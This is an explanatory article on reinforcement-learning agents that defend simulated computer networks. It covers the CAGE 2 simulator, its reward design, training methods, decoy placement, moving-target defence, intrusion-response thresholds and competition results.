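# Reinforcement-learning agents that configure and run network defences: what they can do and how their rewards fail

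## How does a reinforcement-learning agent defend a network?

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents to watch a computer network, decide how to respond to an intrusion and carry out the response without waiting for a human analyst. Much of the research relies on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error rather than from a list of correct responses. After each action, the agent receives a numerical score for the result, and it gradually favours actions that score better. It learns to defend the network over thousands of simulated attacks, which researchers call episodes.

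The blue agent defends the network, the red agent attacks it, and green agents, in simulators that have them, imitate its ordinary users. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that without simulated users, a blue agent may learn to keep attackers out by methods that also disrupt normal traffic. In most of this research, only the blue agent learns. The red agent follows a fixed script and is, for the blue agent, part of the environment, like the machines and the users.

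### One simulated attack

Suppose that red, the attacker, already controls one office computer in CAGE 2, a public simulator of a factory's network. In the first step, red scans a second office computer for open services, while blue, the defending agent, does nothing. Blue then receives an observation, a string of ones and zeros with four bits for each machine. The scanned computer's bits have changed from 0000 to 1000. Blue also receives a reward of 0, because red has gained nothing yet.

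In the second step, red exploits a weak service and gets in with an ordinary user's rights. The bits become 1011. The reward is still 0 because CAGE 2 penalises blue only for machines where red has full administrator rights, or root access.

Blue responds in the third step with Remove, an action that evicts an intruder who lacks root access. Red happens to escalate its rights in the same step. Under the simulator's rules the escalation takes precedence, so Remove fails, red has root access and the reward is -0.1. The bits now read 0010, which means that blue has applied Remove and leaves open whether Remove worked. Blue could spend a step inspecting the machine. It chooses Restore instead, which resets the machine to a clean state and costs 1 point, so the reward for the fourth step is -1. (The bit patterns and the rule for clashing moves are in the developer guide of the Alan Turing Institute's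 *CybORG++*, a corrected release of the simulator.)

That is the whole learning loop: an observation, an action, a reward, and a new state of the network from which the next observation comes. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

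G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) set the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.99 for their baseline learned agent. With this value, the four rewards above add up to about -1.07, compared with -1.1 without discounting, and a penalty of 10 received fifty steps later still counts as about 6. The agent therefore has a reason to accept a small penalty now if that prevents a large one much later in the attack.

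The usual mathematical framework for this loop is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward, without the earlier history. This assumption does not hold for what a defender can see of a network. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security, give the example of an attacker who holds stolen credentials that the defender cannot see. A better description is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the true state without revealing it. The bits 0010 in the third step, for example, are the same whether the machine is clean or red controls it. An agent can partly compensate with memory, either by keeping a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is or by using a recurrent neural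 network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

### How training improves the policy

The simplest way to learn would be to keep a table of the return the agent expects from each action after each observation. In CAGE 2, each of the 13 hosts can show five bit patterns, which allows about 1.2 billion combinations, each with 145 possible actions, so no agent could fill in the table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces it with a neural network, which can estimate returns in situations the agent has never met from their similarity to ones it has.

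A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is the best-known value-based method. Its neural network estimates the return of each available action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses at random so that it also tries actions it currently rates badly. After each step, training checks the estimate against the reward received and the estimated value of the best next action. Suppose the network estimated the value of restoring a certain host at -5. Blue restores it, receives -1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of -3. With γ at 0.99, the better-informed estimate is -1 + 0.99 × (-3), or -3.97, and training moves the old estimate a little way towards it. Over millions of steps, these corrections lower the estimated values of early actions that lead to disasters much later.

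Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* that it uses two estimators, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that evaluates them. If the critic predicted a return of -6 from some point in the attack, and the agent placed a decoy and went on to get -4, the decoy's advantage is 2, the amount by which the return exceeded the prediction. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable in similar situations and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

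One lucky episode could cause a large, harmful change to the policy, so PPO clips each update to discourage large changes. Hammar and colleagues' PPO baseline collected 2,048 steps of experience between updates and used a clip range of 0.2. With that setting, raising an action's probability above 1.2 times its previous value, or lowering it below 0.8 times that value, doesn't improve the training objective any further.

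Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) report in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* that PPO was the most common algorithm among entries to the CAGE 2 competition. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, think that stating a network defence task in terms of observations, actions and rewards is a harder problem than choosing an algorithm. CAGE 2 is the most familiar attempt to do this, and many of the field's experiments depend on its details.

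### The CAGE 2 network

CAGE 2 came out in April 2022, eight months after the first challenge in its series, according to the dates on *CAGE Challenge 4*, TTCP's web page for a later round. TTCP is a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAGE 2 runs on CybORG, an open-source simulator for training attacking and defending agents.

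The network belongs to an imaginary factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet contains five office computers, User0 to User4. The enterprise subnet contains three servers that support the office computers, plus the host from which the defender works. The operational subnet contains three ordinary hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. Firewalls stop the office computers from connecting directly to the operational subnet, so an attacker has to go through the enterprise servers.

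Red starts every episode with root access on User0, and blue can never remove it from there. Without this permanent foothold, blue could end the contest by cleaning one machine. From User0, red must compromise one more office computer. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, User1 and User2 lead to Enterprise server 1, while User3 and User4 lead to Enterprise server 0. Either server leads to Enterprise server 2, which connects to the operational server.

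On the way, red repeats a fixed sequence of discovering which hosts a subnet contains, scanning a host for open services, exploiting a vulnerable service, and escalating its rights to root. The exploit usually gives user-level access but occasionally gives root access immediately. Escalation always succeeds unless blue has removed red first. In the formal model that Hammar and colleagues built from the simulator's source code, escalation also reveals the next host along the route. Once red has root access on the operational server, it can take the last step, Impact, which stops the server's services.

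Blue observes the network through 52 bits, four for each host. The bits distinguish between a host with no detected activity, one that red has scanned, one exploited in the previous turn, one exploited earlier, and one on which blue has used Remove. Blue always sees scans, and it sees most exploits with a probability of 95 percent. According to the guide, an exploit on the operational server is always visible because the only method that works there is a brute-force attack on its login service, which the simulator always shows.

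Blue has 145 actions and can take one per step. The number comes from six kinds of action, most of which need a target.

| Action | What it does | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Nothing | 1 |
| Monitor | Looks broadly over the whole network | 1 |
| Analyse | Shows for certain whether red has exploited a given host | 13 |
| Decoy | Starts one of eight fake services on a given host | 104 |
| Remove | Evicts red from a given host if red lacks root access | 13 |
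| Restore | Resets a given host to a clean state, whatever access red has | 13 |

Blue needs one step to set up a decoy, and Kiely and colleagues report that red in most cases loses at least two steps before it finds out that the service is fake. A decoy only works on a host if it suits the operating system and the open ports. Besides carrying a penalty, Restore also wipes any decoys from the host in Hammar and colleagues' model. It leaves red's knowledge of the host intact, so red can exploit the host again straight away without a new scan.

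Timing also makes defence harder. Both sides choose their actions from the state before the step, so red may already have changed the position blue is responding to. When two actions on the same host conflict in a step, a fixed order of precedence applies. An exploit takes precedence over a decoy or a Restore, while an escalation overrides Remove but is overridden by Restore. A good policy must anticipate red to some extent, and a Restore made one step too early can lose a point without any benefit.

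CAGE 2 has two scripted attackers that do damage. B-line is scripted with the network's layout and takes the shortest path to the operational server, so it never touches the three other operational hosts. Meander starts without knowing the layout. It works through one subnet at a time and tries to gain root access on every host there before it moves to the next. At each step it takes the first available action on a fixed list: Impact, scanning a subnet, scanning a host, escalating, and exploiting. Foley and colleagues recorded the first four steps of both attackers and found that scans of two different hosts within those steps identify the attacker as Meander.

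A third script, Sleep, does nothing, to test whether blue leaves the network alone when it isn't under attack. Researchers have since added others. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026), which still uses CAGE 2, lists RedSwitch, an attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps.

### The CAGE 2 reward

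The reward function follows from what the designers wanted: keep red out, keep the machines working and above all protect the operational server. Kiely and colleagues write it for a single step as

R = -0.1 × (H - 1) - S - B - 10 × I

where H is the number of user hosts on which red has root access and S is the number of servers. B is 1 if blue used Restore in that step, and I is 1 if red carried out Impact on the operational server; otherwise they are 0. The subtraction of 1 from H takes out User0, for which blue cannot be blamed.

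In one example step, red holds the foothold, two more user hosts and one server, while blue restores a different host. H is 3, so the user hosts subtract 0.2 from the reward. The server and the restore each subtract 1. Red has not reached Impact, so the last term is 0, and the reward is -0.2 - 1 - 1 = -2.2.

The Alan Turing Institute's guide, written from experience with the code, gives two details missing from the formula. The three ordinary hosts in the operational subnet count at the lower rate of 0.1, like office computers. After an Impact, the penalty of 10 recurs at every step until blue restores the server, even if red does nothing more. An agent that fails to restore the server after an early Impact can therefore lose several hundred points in one episode.

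No term in the formula is positive, so the best possible total is 0, which blue gets if red never gains root access beyond the foothold and blue never uses Restore. An agent can learn to exploit the relative sizes of the penalties, since leaving one office computer under red's control for ten steps loses as many points as restoring it once. The competition ran each blue agent against each attacker in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes for every combination.

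The original program did not always apply the game's rules correctly. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty, that blue's observations missed attacks on some hosts more often than they should have, and that one type of decoy was mistaken for another. They released a repaired version along with MiniCAGE, a lighter rewrite that can simulate thousands of networks at once on one processor. In their tests, MiniCAGE ran up to about 950 times faster than the original. It also reduces the decoy choice to one action per host, which automatically places the strongest decoy. To check that the game was still the same, they ran six pairs of simple attackers and defenders in both versions for 500 episodes each, and the rewards matched almost perfectly.

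### Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan, another simulator from 2022, leaves out nearly all of this detail, including operating systems, ports and named exploits. It represents the network as a graph of linked nodes, and the attacker spreads along the links. The defender observes which nodes are linked, how vulnerable each node is, and whether the attacker has compromised it.

Researchers can set the rest to suit their question. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, arranged 2 to 50 nodes in a line with a fixed entry point and made every node fully vulnerable, so that red's attacks never failed. Red attacked in 90 percent of steps and did nothing in the rest. Blue could scan the network or restore a node, and in some experiments it could also place a decoy. These networks are much simpler than a company's, which makes an agent's odd behaviour easier to explain.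 With two nodes and two actions there are few possible causes, whereas in CAGE 2 the cause could lie in any one of many rules.

### Why training takes place in simulators

An agent that learns by trial and error mostly makes mistakes early in training. On a working network, it would reset machines while people were using them and let intruders reach the servers. Training there would also take far too long. Bates and colleagues trained each of their agents in MiniCAGE for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 attacks of 100 steps each, and they trained 25 separate agents for each setting they compared. Their experiments together used about 1,478 processor-days.

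Logs of past attacks are not enough to teach an agent to defend a network. Hammar and colleagues proved that in CAGE 2 a defender cannot work out the effects of its actions from its observations alone. They constructed two versions of the system that produce identical observations but different rewards after the same intervention. To tell them apart, a defender needs either a model of the system or controlled experiments on it. A simulator provides the model and allows the experiments to be run without putting a real network at risk.

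Emulation, which runs actual software on virtual machines, falls between simulation and a real network. Foley and colleagues describe CybORG's emulator, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Emulators are more realistic than simulators but much slower, so most training happens in simulation. This leaves a sim-to-real gap between the network an agent trains on and any network it might later protect.

### Why network defence is unlike chess

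Reinforcement learning became known through games, which fit its framework of steps and rewards well. In chess, players take turns, the rules define when the game ends, and the result is the score. A network under attack has no built-in turns, end point or score, so the designers of a simulator have to define them.

Simulators divide network activity into turns, which real networks don't have. Hundreds of processes run at once on a modern computer, and packets travel between machines that share no clock. Hicks and colleagues call dividing this activity into steps sequence modelling. The discount factor and a fixed episode length normally assume that every step takes the same amount of time. The simulator can also miss events that happen within a step. Bates and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker holds three nodes partway through a step and the defender cleans one before the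 step ends, so the observation and the reward reflect only two compromised nodes. The attacker might have copied data from the third node while holding it, but the simulator would have no record of that breach.

A defender also has no final win like checkmate in chess, because an attacker who fails today can return tomorrow. CAGE 2 ends after a set number of steps, whatever the red agent (the attacker) is doing.

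The agent's score has to combine two aims that share no natural unit: disrupting attackers and not disrupting everyone else. In chess, only the result counts, so nobody has to weigh one aim against another. Hicks and colleagues describe a typical reward function for network defence that gives -2 for a compromised host, -1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Experts choose such numbers by judgment, but the agent treats them as exact and will give up a host whenever doing so yields a higher total reward.

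## Which defensive decisions have agents been trained to make?

CAGE 2 gives one agent the whole job of defending a network. Researchers have also trained agents for narrower decisions: where to put decoys, when to change a network's addresses, how to direct or limit traffic, and when to act on a suspected intrusion. The learning loop is the same in every case, but the decisions differ in how much the defender can see and how much an unnecessary action harms ordinary users.

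### Placing decoys

A honeypot is a decoy machine or service with no ordinary business use, so anyone who connects to it is a suspect. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) explains that defenders can deploy only a limited number of honeypots, and that attackers adapt to the defences they observe. It describes earlier work by Sayed and colleagues, who treated honeypot placement as a game on an attack graph, a map of the routes an attacker could take. They calculated how the defender should randomise placements to minimise how much an attacker could exploit them.

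In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) trained blue agents by trial and error. They used PPO in the Cyberwheel simulator, on a network of 15 hosts in three subnets. At each step, blue can deploy a decoy, remove one or do nothing. For each real host, it observes whether the detector has raised an alert in this step and whether it has ever raised one. The detector raises alerts when red acts on a decoy. Red follows a script that scans the network, moves from host to host, escalates its privileges and finally does damage, which the simulator calls an impact.

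The reward combines a score for the action of the defender (blue) with a score for the action of the attacker (red), which ranges from 1 for a ping sweep to 50 for an impact. Red's actions lower blue's reward when they hit a real host and raise it when they hit a decoy. In the baseline reward, which human experts wrote, blue loses 20 points for placing a decoy, 1 for removing one and none for doing nothing. Mukherjee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, for a reward that would make the defender more "proactive". Its first version gave blue 20 points for each decoy and deducted 5 for doing nothing. After a refined request, the model produced a version that deducted 5 points for placing a decoy or for doing nothing.

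The model also rewrote the values of red's actions to describe a "stealthy" and an "aggressive" attacker. The team tested each of the nine resulting combinations in 50 episodes. The table shows how many steps passed before red's first impact in at least 95 percent of episodes, so higher numbers are better for blue.

| Values given to red's actions | Expert reward (-20 per decoy) | First model reward (+20) | Second model reward (-5) |
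|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

With the original values, the agent that earned 20 points per decoy placed far more decoys than the expert-reward agent and held red off for less time. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a defender should switch between policies depending on the attacker it meets. I don't think the experiment supports that, because red's script behaved the same way in all nine combinations. Only the points attached to its actions changed, so the table compares nine reward functions against one attacker.

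Some newer systems deploy a honeypot only in response to a suspected attacker. In the prototype in *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025), the agent looks at recent events from a single source address and chooses to deploy a honeypot or wait. If it deploys one, the system silently forwards that visitor's later traffic to it. The reward comes later and depends on what the visitor does with the honeypot.

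### Changing addresses and settings

An attacker usually has to map a network before doing much harm, and the map stays useful as long as the network stays the same. Moving-target defence keeps changing addresses, routes or software so that the map goes out of date. Most of these changes interrupt something, so the defender has to decide what to change and when.

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, built an early learned version with ten servers. At each step the attacker can probe one server, and the defender can reimage one, which means reinstalling it from a clean copy. A probe takes over the server with probability

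1 - e^(-0.05 × (n + 1))

where n is the number of probes since the server was last clean. The first probe succeeds about 5 percent of the time and the eleventh about 42 percent. Reimaging removes the attacker and sets n back to zero, but takes the server offline for seven steps.

For each server, the defender observes whether it is online, how long until it returns if it is offline, how many probes it has received, and the time since the last probe and the last reimaging. The defender can't see who controls the server. A server that hasn't been probed recently may be safe, or the attacker may have stopped probing because it already has control.

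The defender's reward rises with the share of servers that are both online and under its control. Reimaging a server carries no separate penalty, but the defender loses reward during the seven steps the server is offline. Eghtesad and colleagues, who used a discount factor of 0.99, note that with 0.9 the best policy may be never to reimage, because the benefit may come much later.

The attacker and defender both learned using Deep Q-Networks within a procedure called double oracle. The procedure starts with a few simple strategies for each side and finds a mix for each such that neither side gains by changing its own mix. It then trains a new attacker against the defender's mix and a new defender against the attacker's, adds both to the pool, and repeats until new policies no longer help. This took about four training runs per side and six hours in total. In two runs with the same settings,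 the defender scored 87.3 and 88.7 out of a possible 98.2. A defender that never reimaged scored 47.7 against a scripted attacker that kept probing whichever server it had already probed most.

In a variant where offline servers counted as safe, the defender scored 98.2, as if nobody had attacked. Downtime no longer lowered its score, so it could reimage servers freely. Such a defender suits an owner who cares only about keeping data secret, but it would be useless for a shop that needs its website up.

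Moving-target defence is even riskier in a factory or a power grid, where a lost message can disturb a physical process. Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, trained a PPO agent to shuffle network addresses at SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The agent picks a target interval between shuffles to balance unpredictability against the stability of the plant. The system varies that interval randomly by up to 25 percent, within limits of 120 and 600 seconds, so that an attacker can't learn the schedule. Before each change, a learned model of the plant forecasts water levels and acidity, and a safety shield blocks the change if the forecast leaves the permitted range. Existing connections can finish their exchanges before the old addresses disappear.

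BALLAST reduced the success of an attacker's network scan by 85 percent and caused no safety violations in 50 runs. RL-MTD, the most similar earlier learned defence, caused five. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that BALLAST's true violation rate could still be up to 5.8 percent. That would be high for a working plant. They accepted slightly weaker deterrence in return for stability.

*ROAM* (2026) trained a Deep Q-Network agent to remap the sensors of a smart grid so that an attacker who falsifies readings can't tell which sensor is which. The agent learned to shuffle about 75 percent of the sensors at every step. It detected more than 90 percent of attacks and kept the error in the grid's estimated state below 10 percent.

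But a simple timer can also do well. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) changed the traffic paths through a small emulated company network at fixed intervals of 10 to 30 seconds, without using learning. The shortest intervals reduced the success rate of three multi-stage attacks to between 4 and 20 percent without interrupting service, and throughput rose by up to 30.9 percent. Results like these are a baseline for judging whether a learned policy is worth its extra complexity.

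Changing a network's configuration on a timer works less well where each change breaks connections. According to *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026), shuffling addresses at fixed intervals would interrupt active charging sessions every time, causing the same disruption as an attacker would. The paper therefore favours making changes in response to signs of an attack.

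### Directing and limiting traffic

A defender can also redirect traffic without changing the machines themselves. In software-defined networking, a central controller sets the forwarding rules for all the switches, so a program can reroute or block traffic within moments. Firewall rules also control traffic, but less precisely.

*Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs* (Sahu, Paul and Macwan, 2026) describes agents trained to steer an attacker away from the equipment of a simulated electricity network. The attacker sits between the control centre and a remote unit that reports measurements and operates breakers. The routers try to send the attacker's traffic to honeypots, where a language model imitates the unit's replies.

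In an earlier version, one agent controlled every router. It had so many combinations of actions to explore that it learned slowly and its rewards were unstable. Sahu and colleagues now give each router its own agent. Each one observes its rate of dropped packets, how busy its connections are, signs of suspicious traffic and the share of traffic redirected. Its action is to choose the outgoing connection. The network part of the reward is

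R = λ₁ × (share of attack packets reaching honeypots) - λ₂ × (share reaching real units) - λ₃ × (network degradation)

where the three λ values are weights. If all the weights are 1, 70 percent of the attack packets reach honeypots, 30 percent reach real units and degradation is 0.2, the reward is 0.7 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.2. A second part concerns the electricity supply: 20 points once every critical load has power, and -1 for each critical load still without it. If the agents have met only one of the two goals, they receive only the part for the goal they have missed. They therefore can't make up for a blackout by trapping more packets.

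Throttling is the corresponding decision in a denial-of-service attack, where an attacker floods a server with requests. The defender limits how much traffic each router passes on, usually without knowing for certain which requests are genuine. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. Router A carries 40 genuine requests and 10 hostile ones, while router B carries 20 genuine and 130 hostile. Halving the traffic at both routers keeps the server running but lets only 30 genuine requests through. If router A passes everything and router B passes a third, the server still receives 100 requests, but about 47 of them are genuine.

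In a reinforcement-learning version of this task, the agent would observe traffic levels at the routers, set the traffic limits, and be rewarded for genuine requests served, with a penalty for overload. Computing that reward requires labels for genuine traffic, which are available in a simulator but generally not in a real network. Researchers were training agents to mitigate denial-of-service attacks well before the current cyber gyms. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) lists this work among the established uses of reinforcement learning in security, along with honeypot placement.

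### Deciding when to respond

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), by Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, trains an agent to decide when to block the public gateway through which an organisation serves its clients, and which attackers can also use. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives the numbers of new severe alerts, new warnings and new login attempts. It can either continue or stop. Stopping blocks the gateway, which ends both the service and any intrusion. Choosing when to stop is known in mathematics as an optimal-stopping problem, as is choosing when to sell an asset or replace a worn machine.

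The defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way, but it can keep a running probability, known as its belief. Each update has two parts. If the belief is b and an intrusion starts with probability p per step, the belief first rises to

b′ = b + p × (1 - b)

because an attack may have begun since the last step. The defender then compares how likely the new alert counts would be with and without an intrusion. If they are L times as likely during an intrusion, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

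b′ × L / (b′ × L + 1 - b′)

Suppose the belief is 0.10 and p is 0.01. The first part of the update raises the belief to 0.109. If the alert counts are three times as likely during an intrusion as without one (L = 3), the new belief is about 0.27. A quiet step, with L below 1, would usually lower the belief.

Suppose the defender has a single chance to act. Intervening prevents all harm but carries a penalty of 5, while an unanswered intrusion carries a penalty of 20. If b is the defender's belief that there is an intrusion, the expected penalty for doing nothing is 20 × b, so the defender should intervene when b exceeds 0.25. At a belief of 0.109, the expected penalty for doing nothing is 2.2, which is better than intervening, but at 0.27 it is 5.4, which is slightly worse. There is only one threshold because the expected penalty for doing nothing rises steadily with the belief while the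 penalty for intervening stays the same.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) uses almost the same calculation to decide when to isolate part of a company network. Its threshold is the cost of intervening divided by the product of the exploit's chance of success and the expected loss. This comes to about 0.219, which the belief passed after 58 seconds in the paper's simulation. With a threshold of 0.176, the response came after 15 seconds.

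#### What changes over many steps

In a longer attack, a defender that waits gets another set of alerts and can still intervene later. Waiting also keeps the service running but gives a real intruder more time. The value of waiting therefore depends on all the decisions that may follow.

In Hammar and Stadler's reward function, the defender gains 100 for stopping an intrusion and loses 100 for stopping before one has started. It also gains 10 for each step of service and loses 100 for each step with an intruder inside. If the defender believes with probability b that an intrusion has started, stopping now is worth 100 × b - 100 × (1 - b), or 200b - 100, on average. Continuing for one step is worth 10 - 100b on average, plus any later rewards. A defender that ignored later rewards would stop once b reached 110/300, or about 0.367.

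The paper includes a small example that can be solved exactly. An intrusion starts with probability 0.2 per step, and each step produces 0 to 4 alerts in normal operation or 0 to 5 during an intrusion, with every number equally likely. The best threshold is 0.357, which can be checked by hand because a defender near that level should stop at the next step whatever the alerts show. By then, the belief b will have risen on average to b + 0.2 × (1 - b), and stopping will be worth 160b - 60. Waiting one step adds 10 - 100b, so waiting and then stopping is worth 60b - 50 in total. Stopping immediately is worth 200b - 100, and the two values are equal when b is 5/14, or 0.357.

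The two thresholds are close here only because of the numbers chosen. In general, the value of waiting has no simple formula, but the best policy still has a single threshold. The proof relies on the best achievable value being a convex function of the belief, which means that between any two points its graph lies on or below the straight line joining them. The value of stopping is a straight line. If stopping is best at two beliefs, the best achievable value can't be above that line anywhere between them, and it can't be below the line because stopping is always available. So stopping is best everywhere in between, and the beliefs at which the defender should stop form one unbroken range.

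That range also includes certainty, so it runs from some threshold up to 1. If the defender knows an intruder is inside, stopping earns 100, while waiting one step loses 90 and can earn at most 100 later.

#### Learning the threshold

To calculate the belief exactly, the defender needs to know how often each combination of alerts occurs with and without an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler measured these frequencies in an emulated network of 31 machines and used them to build a fast simulator. Their PPO agent saw only the running totals of the three counts and the time elapsed. It still learned something close to a threshold, stopping with high probability once the total number of alerts passed about 130. Its reward was close to that of an ideal defender that knows when the intrusion starts. A defender that stopped at the first alert acted too early in 80 percent of episodes.

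Their second paper, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, replaces the single drastic action with three, which the defender must use in a fixed order. The defender first revokes user certificates, which recovers stolen accounts, then adds a firewall rule that drops traffic from addresses the detection system has flagged, and finally blocks all incoming traffic. Each action has its own threshold for how much evidence of an intrusion it requires. If higher alert counts point more strongly to an intrusion, each later threshold is at least as high as the one before.

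Because thresholds are enough, the agent only has to find three numbers, which makes learning much easier. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, T-SPSA, changes all the thresholds slightly in random directions, simulates one attack with those changes and one with the opposite changes, and moves the thresholds towards the values that gave the better result. After 10,000 training episodes, its policies prevented nearly all intrusions, and it learned considerably faster than PPO. It did less well against the two more skilled attackers, whose alerts mostly looked like those of normal operation. The thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) includes this work and keeps the same formulation.

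Hammar and Stadler's agents learn only when to act, since the order of the actions is fixed. The agent in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) also chooses the target. It defends a network in which three supervisory computers control two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, it receives counts of the packets travelling between parts of the network and can reset one computer, one tank process or the whole system, or do nothing. The penalty is 10 per step for a corrupted tank. For a computer, it is 0.2 once the attacker has scanned it, 1.5 once the attacker has broken in and 3.5 once the attacker has learned how to control the tanks from it. Resets are also penalised, by 2 for a computer, 3 for a tank process and 12 for the whole system.

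With these penalties, the one-step calculation can go badly wrong. Suppose the defender resets a computer only when the expected penalty for leaving it alone in the current step exceeds the 2-point penalty for a reset. Even if the defender is certain that the attacker has broken in, the penalty for leaving the computer alone is only 1.5 points, so it waits. But that penalty of 1.5 points or more recurs at every step while the computer stays compromised, and the attacker gets closer to the tanks, so resetting can be the better choice when later steps are counted.

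The model has 7,500 possible states, so a single belief is also no longer enough. Le and Stadler approximate the belief with 500 sampled guesses about the state, update them as new packet counts arrive, and feed a summary of them to PPO. In simulation, the resulting agent had lower costs than a threshold rule like the one above against all three scripted attackers. Its costs were close to those of an agent that could see the true state, both in simulation and on an emulated copy of the plant. Giving PPO the latest packet counts instead of a belief worked less well. The model treats resets as immediate and doesn't yet include the plant's safety limits.

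### How the decisions trade security against service

| Decision | What users may lose | How the reward counts the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Placing decoys | Little, since ordinary users have no reason to contact a decoy | A fixed price per decoy in the expert reward |
| Changing addresses or settings | Servers while they are offline, or connections that a change breaks | Lost reward for offline servers, or a limit that the agent can't cross |
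| Directing or limiting traffic | Genuine packets that the network delays or drops | A penalty for network degradation |
| Responding to an intrusion | One machine during a reset, or the whole service if the gateway closes | A price for each reset, or a penalty for stopping too early |

Placing decoys is the easiest decision. A badly placed decoy wastes money and attention, but the real machines keep working, so the defender can act on weak evidence. Closing a gateway is the hardest, because it blocks every customer along with every intruder. Closing it on a false alarm disrupts the service as much as closing it during a real attack.

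Moving-target defence causes some disruption before there is any sign of an attack, and how much depends heavily on the network. Changing paths every ten seconds did no harm in Farhad and colleagues' small company network, while changing addresses on a schedule would cut off drivers charging their cars. Farhad and colleagues also found that 90 percent of the earlier studies they compared acknowledge a trade-off between security and performance, but none combines the two in a measure that would show whether the protection justifies the lost performance.

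Most of these systems penalize disruption in the reward, so the agent will accept any amount of it if the expected gain in security is large enough. BALLAST instead rules out changes that its model predicts would be unsafe. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues chose this because a penalty limits only the average, and a single unsafe excursion can damage equipment. This protection depends on the accuracy of the model's forecasts, so they added a separate check based on the water flowing in and out of the tanks.

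## How well do trained agents defend simulated networks?

In simulators, trained agents prevent most of the damage an undefended network would suffer, at least when they face the attackers they trained against. The best evidence comes from the CAGE competitions, which run every submitted defender on the same task against the same scripted attackers. CAGE 2 ran from April to July 2022, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page, and later papers still compare their agents with its leading entries.

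Kiely and colleagues, who organised CAGE 2, report that they received 18 agents and could evaluate 16, though their results table has 17 rows and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group counted 20 submissions. Each agent defended against three attackers, in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Its total score is the sum of its average scores in these nine settings, each taken over 1,000 episodes. A perfect defence scores 0. Almost every agent scored exactly 0 against the attacker that does nothing, so the ranking depended mainly on the other two attackers, B-line, which heads straight for the operational server, and Meander, which takes over one subnet at a time.

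*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) lists the organisers' baselines beside the results of the paper's own team at Apple. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) gives the winner's score in each setting.

| Defender | Total score | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | -3,112.2 | -1,134.0 | -972.4 |
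| Acts at random | -2,015.6 | -726.9 | -566.4 |
| Restores a host after an alert | -823.9 | -184.3 | -192.6 |
| Baseline PPO | -95.5 | -30.2 | -22.2 |
| Apple's ensemble | -57.1 | -11.5 | -19.5 |
| Cardiff University's winner | -54.6 | -13.8 | -16.6 |

Without a defence, B-line takes more than 11 points per step. Red can take less than 6 points per step in total without stopping the operational server, so the server must be down for most of the episode. Restoring after each alert reduces the loss to 184 points over 100 steps. The restores account for at most 100 of those points, so red's attacks account for at least 84.

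Cardiff's agent lost 54.6 points over the 360 steps of the six settings that matter, or about 0.15 points per step. That is the penalty for leaving the attacker in control of one or two office computers.

### Specialists for each attacker

A CAGE 2 defender doesn't know in advance which attacker it will face. Kiely and colleagues describe this as a problem for a single policy, because one trained against one attacker does badly against the other, and one trained against both is weaker against each than a specialist would be. One of Apple's agents, trained mostly against Meander, lost 18.2 points to Meander in 100 steps, slightly fewer than Apple's best ensemble. But it lost 19.8 points to B-line, while the ensemble lost 11.5.

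Hierarchical PPO avoids the compromise. A team called Mindrake used it to win CAGE 1, the smaller competition that ended in February 2022. According to Wolk and colleagues, the team trained one PPO policy against B-line and another against Meander, then a third only to choose between them. During an attack, the third policy selects one of the two based on the observation, and the selected policy chooses the defensive action.

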